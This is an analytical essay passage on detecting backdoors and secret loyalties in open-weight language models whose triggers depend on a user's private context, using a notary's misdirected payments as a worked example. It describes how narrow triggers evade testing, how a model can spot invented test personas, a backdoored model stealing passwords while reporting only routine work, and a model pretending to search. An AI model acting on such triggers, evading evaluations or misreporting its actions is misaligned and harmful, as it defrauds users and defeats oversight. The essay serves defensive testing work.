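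Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often part of a trigger sets off the payload. They used a trigger of five tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads, and tested 100 random subsets of each size. In Gemma-3-270m, a very small Google model, one token set off the payload roughly half the time. The rates were also high in Llama-3.1-8B, especially with three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or retraining method, so a tester can't tell in advance how much a partial trigger will help.

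Older work found sharper limits on how far a phrase can differ from the trigger and still work. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the trigger "tell me seriously" worked 99.23 per cent of the time on one dataset, but "seriously" alone worked 20.94 per cent. The trigger in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) was "James Bond". "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" still worked notably often, though less than the original, and "Bond James" did much worse. The results in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) are more encouraging for testers, because words other than the original trigger could also set off harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

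Even at the lowest of these rates, one in five, a tester would see the payload within a few dozen attempts. But all of these triggers were strings, and a fact about a person can't be broken into fragments in the same way. The closest equivalent to a partial trigger is a similar person, such as a solicitor instead of a notary, or a notary in a neighbouring country.

Lamerton and Roger tested conditions of that kind, and their results depend on how careful the attacker is. The version trained without examples of when to hold back often misfired when the user held no extreme views. It also responded to the wrong politician in 19 of 100 conversations, although the grader's errors suggest that the true figure is nearer 13. These wrong-politician responses clustered on politicians of the same political type as the principal, which suggests that the model had learned to favour a kind of politician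 rather than one man, so a tester who guessed roughly right would have exposed it. The main versions, which were trained with such examples, rarely misfired in either way.

Fuzziness therefore helps testers against a careless attacker, but much less against a careful one. Even a careful attacker can rule out only the near matches he thinks of, so a model might still misfire on kinds of people he didn't consider. Nobody seems to have measured how many near matches remain when the trigger depends on the user.

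### The cost of trying every condition

Lamerton and Roger point out that an auditor could in principle find a loyalty by testing every plausible condition with every plausible principal and looking for combinations that stand out. They suggest about 20 Petri conversations for each combination. With 50 conditions and 50 principals, that makes

50 × 50 × 20 = 50,000 conversations.

They call a search over even a moderately broad set of possibilities computationally prohibitive. That is true for a volunteer. At an invented price of €0.10 per conversation, a search of 50,000 conversations would cost her €5,000 for one model, and she would have to repeat it for the next version. That number is manageable for a security company. CrowdStrike sent more than 25,000 requests to each model it tested, although these were single questions, not long conversations.

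False alarms add only modestly to the number of conversations a tester must run. Suppose a clean model gives loyal-looking answers in 10 per cent of conversations, and the tester flags any combination with 6 or more such answers out of 20. The tester would then flag about 28 of the 2,500 combinations by chance. Repeating those 28 with 200 conversations each would add 5,600 conversations to the original 50,000. A combination that triggered a real loyalty in half of its conversations would almost always be flagged. The method fails when clean models already look loyal most of the time, as the smallest one did under Petri's pressure. The tester then needs matched controls.

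The list of principals may also be short. In a May 2026 blog post, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Dave Banerjee, who co-wrote *AI Integrity*, counts roughly 25 high-priority principals: senior officials of hostile states, officials of the United States and its allies who might misuse such a model, and the leaders of AI companies. Including every technical insider at the leading companies would add 500 to 2,000 more, whom he rates as low priority. The search above needs only 25,000 conversations for 25 principals, but two million for 2,000.

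Banerjee is thinking of the most advanced models and of attempts to seize power. But anybody can retrain an open-weight model and upload the result, so the principal behind a copy on a public site might be a thief whose name isn't on any list. A tester looking for theft doesn't need the name, because something is wrong if the assistant sends the buyer's money to any account except the seller's. The tester therefore doesn't have to multiply the number of conversations by the number of possible principals, and 50 conditions need only 1,000 conversations.

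So the difficulty lies mainly with the conditions. Fifty yes-or-no facts about a user can be combined into 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, but a tester can check many combinations at once. If she writes 500 personas and gives each a random half of the 50 facts, any particular triple will be complete in about one persona in eight, or roughly 62 of them. A payload that appears 70 per cent of the time when triggered would then show up in more than 40. A patient tester with a good method could therefore find a trigger that joins several common facts.

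Some facts exclude one another, so testers cannot combine them in a single persona. A persona normally has one country and one profession, so 200 countries and 500 professions make 100,000 pairs to test separately. If the payload is unmistakable and appears 70 per cent of the time, two conversations per pair would catch it about nine times in ten. Testing every pair might therefore take 200,000 conversations, which a company could afford.

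The search becomes unmanageable with narrower conditions, such as one person's name, one employer among millions, or a sum above some threshold in a certain kind of sale. A tester can't list them all and has no reason to try one before another. Matsuoka also includes conditions that aren't facts about the user, such as something that builds up over several turns of a conversation. He concludes that the space of triggers grows combinatorially and depends on the whole system around the model.

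An attacker who wants to target most of the notaries in a country needs a trigger condition simple enough to fit them all, so a tester with a list of professions can find it. The easiest condition to hide is one that fits a single valuable target.

### What an invented persona lacks

Persona tests do cover coarse facts about a user. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), every test assistant has standing instructions that include the user's name, location and internet address. Depending on the version, the trigger is a city such as Reykjavik, a block of internet addresses, the language of the request, or a formal way of writing. The researchers change only that detail and see whether the assistant reacts.

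An outside tester could do the same without knowing the trigger or living in Iceland. Anyone who tries a few dozen languages will include French and Arabic. A list of the world's capitals includes Reykjavik, though a list of the thousand largest cities doesn't. Address blocks are harder because there are 65,536 of the size used in this experiment, but the tester can type in any address. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen used the same freedom to invent clients for their models.

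The objection to the fourth step goes further, because a model receives only text. If a tester writes a mailbox containing the same evidence as the notary's real one, the trigger function gives the same value for both, and the model can't distinguish the fake mailbox from the real one. The tester could even connect the assistant to a simulated bank, as Krčo and colleagues did when their agents made transfers in a sandbox.

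In principle, a tester could recreate any condition, but she has to write the right evidence without knowing which evidence is right. She will probably fill a fake mailbox with a deed, a few letters from clients and a payment due on Friday. The user's real mailbox has thousands of messages, and the condition might rest on a detail in any of them, such as the software the user's office uses for its register, or the fact that the buyer is a foreign company. A language model can write a thousand convincing letters in an afternoon, but they will contain the sort of detail that the person instructing it had in mind.

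In Lamerton and Roger's audits, Petri usually failed to trigger the behaviour even when it had been told what kind of person to play. Three of their versions displayed the behaviour in 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of the conversations that the researchers had prepared. In 300 conversations that Petri generated with the same three versions, the behaviour appeared 3 times, each time in an audit in which Petri had been told both the condition and the principal.

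The prepared conversations were also invented, by a different language model from the one that produced the training examples. So a synthetic user can work if its writer has a clear idea of what the trigger looks like in practice. A model that doesn't react to Petri's imitation of an angry supporter would probably also ignore many real ones. Lamerton and Roger think that a well-resourced attacker could make the behaviour more reliable, but that would presumably help testers as much as the attacker.

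The condition can also include a sign that the user is genuine. The instructions for auditors who knew the condition listed extreme views, the wish to act, and evidence that "the scenario is real, not a researcher probing". Lamerton and Roger don't report how much that last part mattered on its own. More generally, Forethought treats models' ability to detect evaluation as a limit on behavioural tests for secret loyalties. A model can recognise an invented persona from placeholder names, a history that goes back only a day, or a bank account with only a few neat transactions.

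Banerjee's proposal for catching loyalties also requires realism. He thinks auditors could potentially catch one by subjecting a model to "highly-realistic tests" of the situations in which it would misbehave. A tester can imagine those situations for a loyalty to a head of state, but the most realistic material for testing a backdoor aimed at a particular office is that office's own files.

Some hidden conditions lie outside the downloaded model. Matsuoka distinguishes a backdoor in the weights from a dormant instruction that somebody plants later in an assistant's memory, document store or plug-ins. Either could have the same effect on the user. A tester who runs a fresh copy of the weights in her own harness will never encounter an instruction stored in the memory of the notary's assistant, even if she reproduces every fact about the notary.

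### Real users and the missing central log

A notary's files would be ideal for testing triggers that depend on private circumstances, because they contain her clients' passports, debts and family arrangements. Professional secrecy forbids her to publish them. Most other people would refuse to publish their own records, because the more closely the records match a trigger based on wealth or a sensitive job, the more their owner stands to lose.

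Some users share their conversations. WildChat, for example, is a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. Lamerton and Roger used it to represent ordinary use, and their backdoored models predicted almost the same words on it as the clean ones. That was partly by design, but one would also expect it from any narrow trigger. WildChat contains questions that people typed into a chatbot, without their mailboxes, their bank balances or several months of an assistant's memory.

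The best defense of community testing is that every user is a tester, including the many who don't call themselves one. If ten million people use a model, some are notaries, some are rich, and some will make a large payment this week, so the condition will be met many times without anyone having to invent a persona.

But these users aren't looking for a backdoor, and each of them sees only her own case. The narrow trigger from the earlier example fits 50 people out of ten million. Suppose the assistant misdirects one payment for each of them, and all 50 notice and complain. Suppose also that in an ordinary year one user in a thousand reports a payment that went wrong because of a mistyped number, a fraudulent invoice or an ordinary error by the assistant. That makes 10,000 ordinary complaints, and the total would vary by about 100 from year to year through chance alone, so 50 more would not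 stand out.

Someone who could sort the complaints by profession and country would notice the anomaly. At the ordinary rate, the 200 notaries in the earlier example would make a total of 0.2 complaints a year, so fifty complaints from them would be obvious.

The company behind a closed assistant could in principle do this sorting, because every conversation passes through its servers. It may choose not to look, and its customers may prefer that. When people run an open-weight model at home, as the notary did for privacy, nobody can do the sorting, because each conversation stays on one computer and the developer doesn't know who is using the model.

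Banerjee and Aarne have recommended a centre in which leading AI developers and American security agencies would share information about threats. The centre they describe would connect organisations, so a notary's private computer would have no obvious way to report to it. Detection could be slow even in a centralised system. In their imagined attack on coding agents, the developer discovers the backdoor only after nine months, an invented figure that doesn't seem absurd.

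Third parties hold partial records that could reveal the pattern. A bank can see that 50 customers paid the same unfamiliar account, though not that all 50 used the same assistant. An insurer that covers notaries would receive several similar claims. Members of a small profession also talk to one another, so a trigger based on profession is riskier for the attacker than one based on wealth, since rich people have no association that collects their complaints. None of these records would help much if the attacker sent the stolen money to a different account each time and took it through a slightly worse exchange rate instead of stealing whole payments.

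Without such records, a warning depends on a victim working out that her assistant was to blame, and on other people being able to check her claim. If she posted that her model had changed an account number, volunteers could download the same weights and ask for a payment, but they would get the right account number every time. They would reasonably suspect a typing mistake or a virus on her computer, and she could not prove them wrong without giving them her files.

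### How far the defenders' advantages carry over

A short list of principals is one of five advantages that Banerjee sees for defenders. He argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model acquires bad aims through training without anyone intending it. His argument is mainly about AI companies protecting their own models, so some of it is less useful to outside testers of open weights.

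Banerjee suggests that a method for planting loyalties may come with a method for detecting them. Defenders with enough skill and computing power could run the attacker's procedure themselves, study what it leaves behind, and look for the same signs elsewhere. Researchers who build test models are doing roughly this. Banerjee calls the claim "pretty weak" because he means only that such a pairing is possible. The approach also works only when the defenders' copy of the procedure resembles the attacker's.

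Another advantage he describes is that the company only has to watch its own staff. He expects attackers to have automated AI researchers do the work, instructing them in plain language that monitors could read. Outsiders cannot access those messages. If someone retrained a model at home before uploading it, there may be no monitor.

Banerjee also notes that a company that catches an attacker can fire him, have him prosecuted and shut him out of the industry, then retrain the model with more confidence. He accepts that this works less well against state agents. It also works badly on public download sites, where a person whose model has been exposed can open an account under another name.

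The advantage that carries over best is the ability to give the same job to models from several companies and compare the results, since one attacker is unlikely to have reached all of them. A private user can do this on a small scale, with her real files and without publishing anything, by giving the same payment instruction to assistants built on two different models. The check is weaker if both models descend from the same published weights, because a backdoor in the original may have survived in both, and the two assistants would then give the same wrong account number.

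## What a published test result tells a particular user

When a tester sends a model 100,000 prompts and finds nothing wrong, she learns that the model rarely misbehaves on prompts like hers. The result depends on the prompts as well as the model. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models write absurdly long or repetitive answers to randomly generated prompts. Their estimate for the same model varied substantially with how they generated the prompts. They ask readers to treat their figures as "controlled reference measures", which allow comparisons between models but don't show how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

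Most of the notary's prompts resemble the tester's, but the ones in which she moves a client's money probably don't. Two formulas show how much she can still conclude from such a result.

### The rule of three

A model that passes every test may still have a failure rate above zero. Let *p* be the chance that it fails on a prompt drawn at random from the tested kind. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one at which such a run would happen only one time in twenty:

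(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the statisticians' rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 100,000 tests can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most 3 in 100,000. The rule works well for more than about 30 cases. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a death. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same arithmetic for language models. Its sample of 100,000 conversations had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example of a behaviour whose true rate was about 0.003 per cent.

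The rule holds only if the tests are drawn independently from the inputs that the conclusion is about. A tester who sends 100 prompts a thousand times each has 100,000 answers but has learned very little about any other prompt. The rule also assumes that she recognises every failure. If her grader catches only 80 per cent of them, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 3/(0.8*n*). The model and its settings must also stay the same, which is easier to ensure with downloaded weights than with an online service.

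3/*n* is an upper limit on the failure rate, but people often misread it as an estimate. A model that passed 1,000 tests has a limit of 0.3 per cent, and one that passed 100,000 has a limit of 0.003 per cent. The limits differ only because the first model had fewer tests, so they don't show that it is a hundred times worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against such comparisons, and also against combining several limits. Suppose a payment takes five steps, each with 1,000 clean tests. The five limits add up to 1.5 per cent, but if every step really failed 0.3 per cent of the time, the chance of all five sets of tests coming back clean would be 0.05⁵, or about 3 in ten million. The sum is therefore far more pessimistic than a 95 per cent limit.

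### The chance that every test misses the trigger

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often the model fails on the kind of prompt tested. To judge whether the tests could have exposed a backdoor, the notary needs to know how likely the tests were to trigger it.

Let *q* be the share of test prompts that meet the trigger condition, and *a* the firing rate. A test prompt meets the condition with probability *q*, and the payload then appears with probability *a*, so one test reveals the backdoor with probability *qa* and misses it with probability 1 − *qa*. If the tests are independent,

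*P*(all *n* tests miss) = (1 − *qa*)ⁿ.

When *nqa* is much smaller than 1, the chance of catching the backdoor is about *nqa*. By the same steps as before, a tester needs about 3/(*qa*) tests for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. The formula assumes that she recognises the payload and that it never appears without the trigger.

The attacker controls the firing rate *a*, but if he halves it, he loses half of his thefts while testers need only twice as many tests. The value of *q* depends on what the testers thought to include, and it can vary by a factor of millions without any loss to the attacker.

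### The notary's payments

Suppose that one test prompt in 500 makes the user a notary, one in 200 puts her in the right country, and one in 1,000 involves a payment as large as hers. These shares are invented. If the three facts are independent of one another,

*q* = 1/500 × 1/200 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000,000.

A set of 100,000 tests then has about a 0.1 per cent chance of meeting the condition even once. If the backdoor fires 70 per cent of the time when the condition is met, roughly the rate Lamerton and Roger measured in their test models, the chance of seeing the payload is 0.07 per cent. The tester would need some 430 million prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

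The notary makes 12 such payments a year. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give a formula for the chance that at least one of many prompts brings out a bad behaviour, which they call the aggregate risk. If the *i*-th prompt does so with probability *p*ᵢ, the aggregate risk is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

In the notary's year, *p*ᵢ is 0.7 for each of the 12 payments and, leaving ordinary errors aside, 0 for everything else. Her risk of at least one failure during the year is 1 − 0.3¹² ≈ 0.9999995. The risk is 70 per cent after the first payment and 91 per cent after the second. A model can therefore legitimately pass 100,000 tests and still be almost certain to fail on at least one of her payments that year.

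This calculation assumes that the backdoor exists, which is unlikely for any particular model. The notary also needs a rough estimate of how likely the backdoor was before the tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this point about statistics in general, and recommends that analysts use whatever they know beforehand. Using the 95 per cent limit in later decisions, in an effort to be cautious, can make those decisions worse.

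Suppose she starts with an estimate of one in 1,000 that the model has a backdoor aimed at people like her. She multiplies the odds by 0.9993, the chance that the tests would have missed such a backdoor, and her estimate drops to about one in 1,001. She has learned almost nothing about this risk from the 100,000 clean tests.

Independence is a poor assumption, however, because large payments are much more common in prompts about notaries than in prompts about recipes. If one notary prompt in 20 involves a large payment, and the other shares stay the same, *q* rises fifty-fold to one in two million. A tester who plays a notary raises *q* far more, although she has to guess which evidence matters and only some of her prompts will meet the condition. The table shows the effect of these increases, again with a firing rate of 70 per cent.

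| Test set | Share of prompts meeting the condition | Chance of seeing the payload |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 general prompts, facts independent | 1 in 100 million | 0.07% |
| 100,000 general prompts, facts that go together | 1 in 2 million | 3.4% |
| 50 notary prompts, 1 in 100 with the right evidence | 1 in 100 | 30% |
| 50 notary prompts, 1 in 10 with the right evidence | 1 in 10 | 97% |

If the last set exposed no backdoor, the notary's estimate would drop from one in 1,000 to about one in 38,000. Fifty well-aimed prompts are more informative for her than any number of general ones that a volunteer could run. But a real tester may do worse than the table suggests. Petri succeeded in 3 of 300 conversations with Lamerton and Roger's test models, which puts *qa* at about 1 per cent. At that rate, 50 conversations would have a 39 per cent chance of exposing the backdoor.

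### Tasks like those tested and tasks unlike them

The notary gives her assistant about 2,000 tasks a year. For 1,988 of them (letters, reminders, summaries), she can treat the published tests as a fair sample. The other 12 are the large payments. Her overall failure rate is then

*P*(failure) = 0.994 × *p*₁ + 0.006 × *p*₂,

where *p*₁ is the rate on the ordinary tasks and *p*₂ the rate on the payments.

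The rule of three limits *p*₁ to 3 in 100,000, so she should expect at most 0.06 failures a year on the ordinary tasks, or one every 17 years. It doesn't limit *p*₂. If *p*₂ were 1, her overall failure rate would be about 0.6 per cent, 200 times the published limit.

If a failure on an ordinary task costs her €100 to put right, such failures cost her at most €6 a year on average. If the assistant misdirects one large payment in 1,000 and nobody recovers the money, she loses an average of €10,800 a year (12 × 0.001 × €900,000). Although the tests cover 99.4 per cent of her tasks, almost all of her expected loss would therefore come from the large payments they don't cover.

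Estimating *p*₂ from the published tests assumes that the model behaves the same way regardless of the size of the payment or the identity of the user. This is reasonable for an ordinary model, because copying an account number into a payment form takes the same skill for €900 as for €900,000, and a model that does the first reliably should manage the second. But a model with a private-context trigger can behave differently because of who the user is or how large the payment is.

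Failures can also cluster without any backdoor. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school-level arithmetic problems and recorded where three small models went wrong. In one example for each model, a single value accounted for 81 to 86 per cent of the failures. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, repeatedly failed a question about a juggler when two sevenths of his golf balls were blue, although it could handle other fractions.

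A failure rate averaged over many kinds of input can be accurate and still describe few of the people who rely on it. An attacker would have no reason to make the fraction two sevenths a backdoor trigger, but a user whose work always involved that fraction would have a much higher failure rate than the published average. If the fraction were one of 20 equally common values and caused 82 per cent of the failures, her rate would be about 16 times the average (0.82 × 20).

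### Forecasts of rare behaviour

AI companies test a model on thousands of prompts and then let it answer billions, so their tests can miss rare failures. Several groups have tried to estimate how often such failures occur without running billions of tests.

A prompt that looks harmless may still produce a bad answer if someone sends it often enough. Jones and colleagues measure the chance of a bad answer, *p*, for each prompt in a small test set and convert it to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest prompts, the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the worst prompt among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten.

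The method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution, and the researchers say they didn't study what happens otherwise. A backdoor would cause a problem even if they did, because the method extrapolates from a pattern among the sampled prompts. A model with a sharp trigger jumps from almost never misbehaving to misbehaving 70 per cent of the time, and a sample with no triggered prompts contains no evidence of that jump.

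Other methods steer the search towards failures. A tester who samples at random needs roughly ten million runs to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value. Kim and colleagues need far fewer, 156 times fewer in their best case. Their procedure favours values that have appeared in failures so far, then corrects the final estimate for the uneven sampling. If a round produces no failures, the sampling stays the same, so the procedure would probably never begin to steer towards a trigger that 100,000 general prompts would miss.

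Eshra and colleagues score how bad each answer is, so their search can start without a complete failure. They keep the worst tenth of the prompts, look for similar prompts that score at least as badly, and repeat. If two such rounds are followed by one in which 30 of 100 prompts cross the line for a severe failure, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3 per cent. This took as few as 200 tests for answers that run on too long. Length increases gradually, so the search can work towards longer answers in steps. An account number is either right or wrong, so the search has no such steps to follow unless a careless attacker lets near matches sometimes set off the payload.

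*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to estimate a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt from 500 samples, by sampling from altered versions of the model that produce harmful answers more readily. The method requires the prompt itself, so it could help someone who already has the notary's context, but it doesn't help a tester find that context.

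OpenAI's deployment simulation is the closest anyone has come to testing with real users' contexts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took about 1.3 million past ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of bad replies with the rate after the model's release. Among behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the same categories.

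For GPT-5.4, the forecasts of exact rates were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers can probably fix.

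Their sample would still contain little of what matters to the notary. It left out business customers on the Enterprise plan, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats. The team also rightly removed identifying details, so a trigger that depended on someone's name would have disappeared before the test. Rare conditions are also likely to be missed. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of one million (the chance is a little under 10 per cent). OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives one in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate the test can practically detect. The notary's condition, at one in 100 million, is 500 times rarer.

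### A report that nobody can reproduce

Suppose the notary posts a warning about a misdirected payment, and volunteers with the same weights can't reproduce the misdirection. Because they don't have her context, their failure is only very weak evidence against her claim. But her report isn't strong evidence for it either. In the earlier example, 50 victims were hidden among 10,000 people with ordinary payment errors, so a reader who knew nothing else should give her claim a chance of about one in 200. The volunteers' attempts leave that chance about the same, so readers have good reason to doubt her claim, but the attempts haven't refuted it.

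Unlike the volunteers, she can replay the incident. If she keeps the same weights and settings, and fixes the random choices the software makes when picking words, the same input should produce the same reply. (Eshra and colleagues removed the randomness by having each model always pick its most likely next fragment.) Small rounding differences between machines can change the reply, so she should use the same computer. She also needs the full text that the harness gave the model, not just the visible chat. If the wrong number appears again, she knows it came from the model and its input, not from her typing or a virus that changed the form afterwards.

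Professional secrecy still forbids her from publishing the text she replayed. If she first blacks out the names, letterhead and amounts, she may remove the facts that met the trigger's condition, and the volunteers will again see the model work normally.

Ordinary software has long had the same problem. Companies need the input that made a program crash, but rarely get it because it may contain the customer's private data. *Better bug reporting with better privacy* (Castro, Costa and Martin) describes a method that works out which conditions the input had to satisfy to cause the crash, then generates a new input that satisfies them but is otherwise unrelated to the original. The method also measures how much a report would reveal, so that the customer can decide whether to send it. Nobody can work out such conditions from a language model's weights, so the notary has to find them by experiment.

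### Cutting the context down

Programmers have a standard way of doing this, called delta debugging. They start with an input that makes a program fail, remove a large chunk, and run the program again. If it still fails, they leave the chunk out. If the failure disappears, they put the chunk back and try another, then go on to smaller chunks. They stop when removing any single remaining piece would make the failure disappear. In *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000) applied this to a web browser that crashed after 95 user actions, and their program cut the list to the 3 needed to cause the crash. It also reduced an 896-line web page to the one line that caused a failure.

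The method needs only inputs and outputs, so it also works on language models. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it in *DDOR* to find out why models refuse harmless requests. One model refused to answer "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", and the procedure narrowed the cause to the word "kill". When the researchers replaced "kill" with "terminate", the model answered.

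The notary could do the same with her own context, on her own computer. Suppose the context has eight parts, and the trigger needs a deed in part 2 that shows her profession, a court letter in part 5 that shows her country, and the payment in part 7. Neither half of the context sets off the payload by itself, because the three facts are split between them. She then tries removing a quarter at a time. The payload still appears without parts 3 and 4, so she drops them. Next she removes single parts and finds that 1, 6 and 8 can go too. After a few dozen replays at most, only the deed, the letter and the payment are left.

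Each shortened context is a new input, however, so the payload may fail to appear by chance even when the condition is still met. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, a 2026 paper on elevators and similar systems, warns that relying on a single pass or fail in such cases may lead the procedure to throw out something relevant or keep something irrelevant. With a firing rate of 70 per cent, one replay has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly suggesting that an irrelevant part mattered. Four replays, each using different random choices, reduce that chance to about 0.8 per cent (0.3⁴).

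The smallest context that still produces the wrong number may show that the error did not come from a backdoor. If it includes an email announcing "our new bank details", somebody has probably tricked the assistant with a forged message that would have tricked a model without a backdoor too. If it contains only a profession, a country and a large sum, there is no innocent reason for the number to change. She can then replace the real deed, letter and client names with invented ones. If the payload still appears, she can publish the short text without exposing anyone. Volunteers who run it meet the trigger condition every time, and ten replays by one of them would all miss the payload only about six times in a million.

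This may not work for every trigger. *SkillReducer* (2026), which uses the same procedure to shorten instructions for AI agents, says the test must be monotone, meaning that adding material to an input that already fails never makes the failure go away. A trigger that also requires the absence of something, such as any sign of a test, breaks this rule. A model that acts only when its context contains enough ordinary mail to show that the user is real may also break it. Removing any one letter would not stop the payload, but removing most of them would, and the smallest context that still worked might be hundreds of private letters long.

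*Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) extended the method to isolate the difference between an input that fails and one that doesn't. The notary could then start from a copy of her context in which every mention of her profession refers to another job. If this copy produces the right account number, she can restore the original mentions in groups until the wrong number returns. She would still have to keep the letters to herself, but she could report which fact made the difference, and a tester could test it with his own letters.

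### What published results are good for

General tests are good at finding common failures. A model that makes things up in one answer out of 50 will also do so for the notary, and a few hundred test prompts are enough to reveal it. If her assistant garbles ordinary letters, someone has probably already reported it.

Published test results are also useful for choosing between models. On one of the arithmetic problems that Kim and colleagues tested, two models that both got more than 99.9 per cent of answers right still differed in failure rate by a factor of 2.4. Sheahan and Carroll had models from four companies answer prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. Their ranking of 11 models almost exactly matched the one from Petri's invented scenarios, with a rank correlation of 0.973. They caution that both methods may mostly be measuring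 general quality. A ranking by general quality is still useful, but a backdoored copy of a good model would rank nearly as high as the original. Forecasts based on WildChat are also less reliable for assistants that take actions. For OpenAI's models, the errors in the six categories most closely connected with tool use were about 37 times as large as in the other categories.

A published test is most useful to someone whose situation it included. A programmer with a client in Tibet can learn something from CrowdStrike's study that she couldn't learn from a million prompts that never mention Tibet. Similarly, if a tester published 300 payment tests with a convincing notary persona and no failures, the notary could use the rule of three to put the failure rate for users like that persona at no more than 1 per cent. At 12 payments a year, that would still allow about one misdirected payment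 every eight years. Lowering the limit to one a century would take 3,600 tests with no failures (3 × 12 × 100).

Far fewer tests are enough if the worry is a backdoor that usually works. If a payload fires half the time its condition is met, five tests that meet the condition have only about a 3 per cent chance of missing it. Whether the result applies to the user then depends on how closely the prompts resembled her situation, which she can judge only if the tester published them with the score.

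## Testing an assistant with one's own context

Unlike outside testers, the notary has years of real mail, her clients' papers, and a record of past payments whose correct account numbers she knows. She can't publish any of it, but she can use it to test the assistant in her own office.

The natural method is a paired test, in which the notary runs one task twice, changes a single fact about herself or the payment in between, and compares the results. Researchers use the same design on invented people. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) varies the user's stated age, gender and nationality in requests for advice but keeps the task description the same, which makes a difference in the advice easier to attribute to identity. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) makes three copies of each invented persona's base profile, changing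 only the location in one, only the age group in another and only the gender in the third. Those profiles contain a handful of facts, whereas the notary can change one fact in a context that contains thousands.

### Changing one fact about a payment

Suppose she wants to know whether the assistant will send the €900,000 to the right account. She could proceed as follows:

1. She copies the whole assistant to a spare computer, including the weights, the harness and its settings, the memory and the index of her documents.
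2. She disconnects the copy from the network and replaces the bank and mail connections with stand-ins, small programs that accept an order, write it to a log and return the kind of reply the real bank would send.
3. She picks property sales that she completed last year, sets the copy's clock to the day before each payment, and removes all later mail. Otherwise the model could read the seller's thank-you note.
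4. She runs each task several times as it was, then several times with one fact changed.
5. She compares the account numbers and amounts in the log with the ones she actually used.

The first step is much easier with a local assistant. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), which studies how ChatGPT responds to users' names, explains that outsiders can simulate its experiments by putting a name in the user's custom instructions, but that they cannot perfectly simulate ChatGPT's memory this way. The notary's local assistant keeps its memory in a file on her machine, which she can copy.

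The tester should score the log and ignore the assistant's account of what it did, because the date-triggered model in *Sleeper Cell* stole passwords while its replies mentioned only the routine job.

Changing one fact takes some care because it usually appears in many places. If a notary edits her standing instructions but not her letterhead, the trigger condition still holds. The altered version also has to make sense. A solicitor is a better substitute for a notary than a florist, who would have no reason to hold a house buyer's money. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) expresses 57 attributes through 287 statements, about five wordings for each, and she could vary her wording in the same way.

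She also needs to try a change that shouldn't matter, such as a different client surname, because almost any edit can shift a model's answers a little. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a paper on auditing how models respond to combined identities, uses a similar control. It tests whether "transgender person" and "queer" have a joint effect, then replaces "transgender person" with "woman" to check that the effect is specific to the original label.

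An invented set of results for one sale might look like this:

| Version of the task | Wrong account number in ten runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7 |
| Client's surname changed | 8 |
| Payment moved by a month | 6 |
| Notary becomes solicitor | 0 |
| Her country becomes a neighbouring one | 0 |
| €900,000 becomes €90,000 | 0 |

The trigger in this example requires her profession, her country and a large sum. The surname and the date don't affect it, and the variation from 6 to 8 is due to chance.

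Changing one fact at a time works here even though the trigger requires three conditions, because the user's own context meets all of them and removing any one switches the trigger off. An outside tester who starts from a blank profile and tests each fact alone would never see the payload. Similarly, *LLM GerryMandering* looks for combined effects because tests of single attributes cannot show them.

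If the assistant gave her a wrong account number, she could spot the problem from the runs with her details unchanged, because she knows the right number. She could then compare versions to learn which facts matter. When a task has no single right answer, such as advice on a clause or the tone of a letter to a buyer, she can find a problem only by comparing versions.

### How many runs she needs

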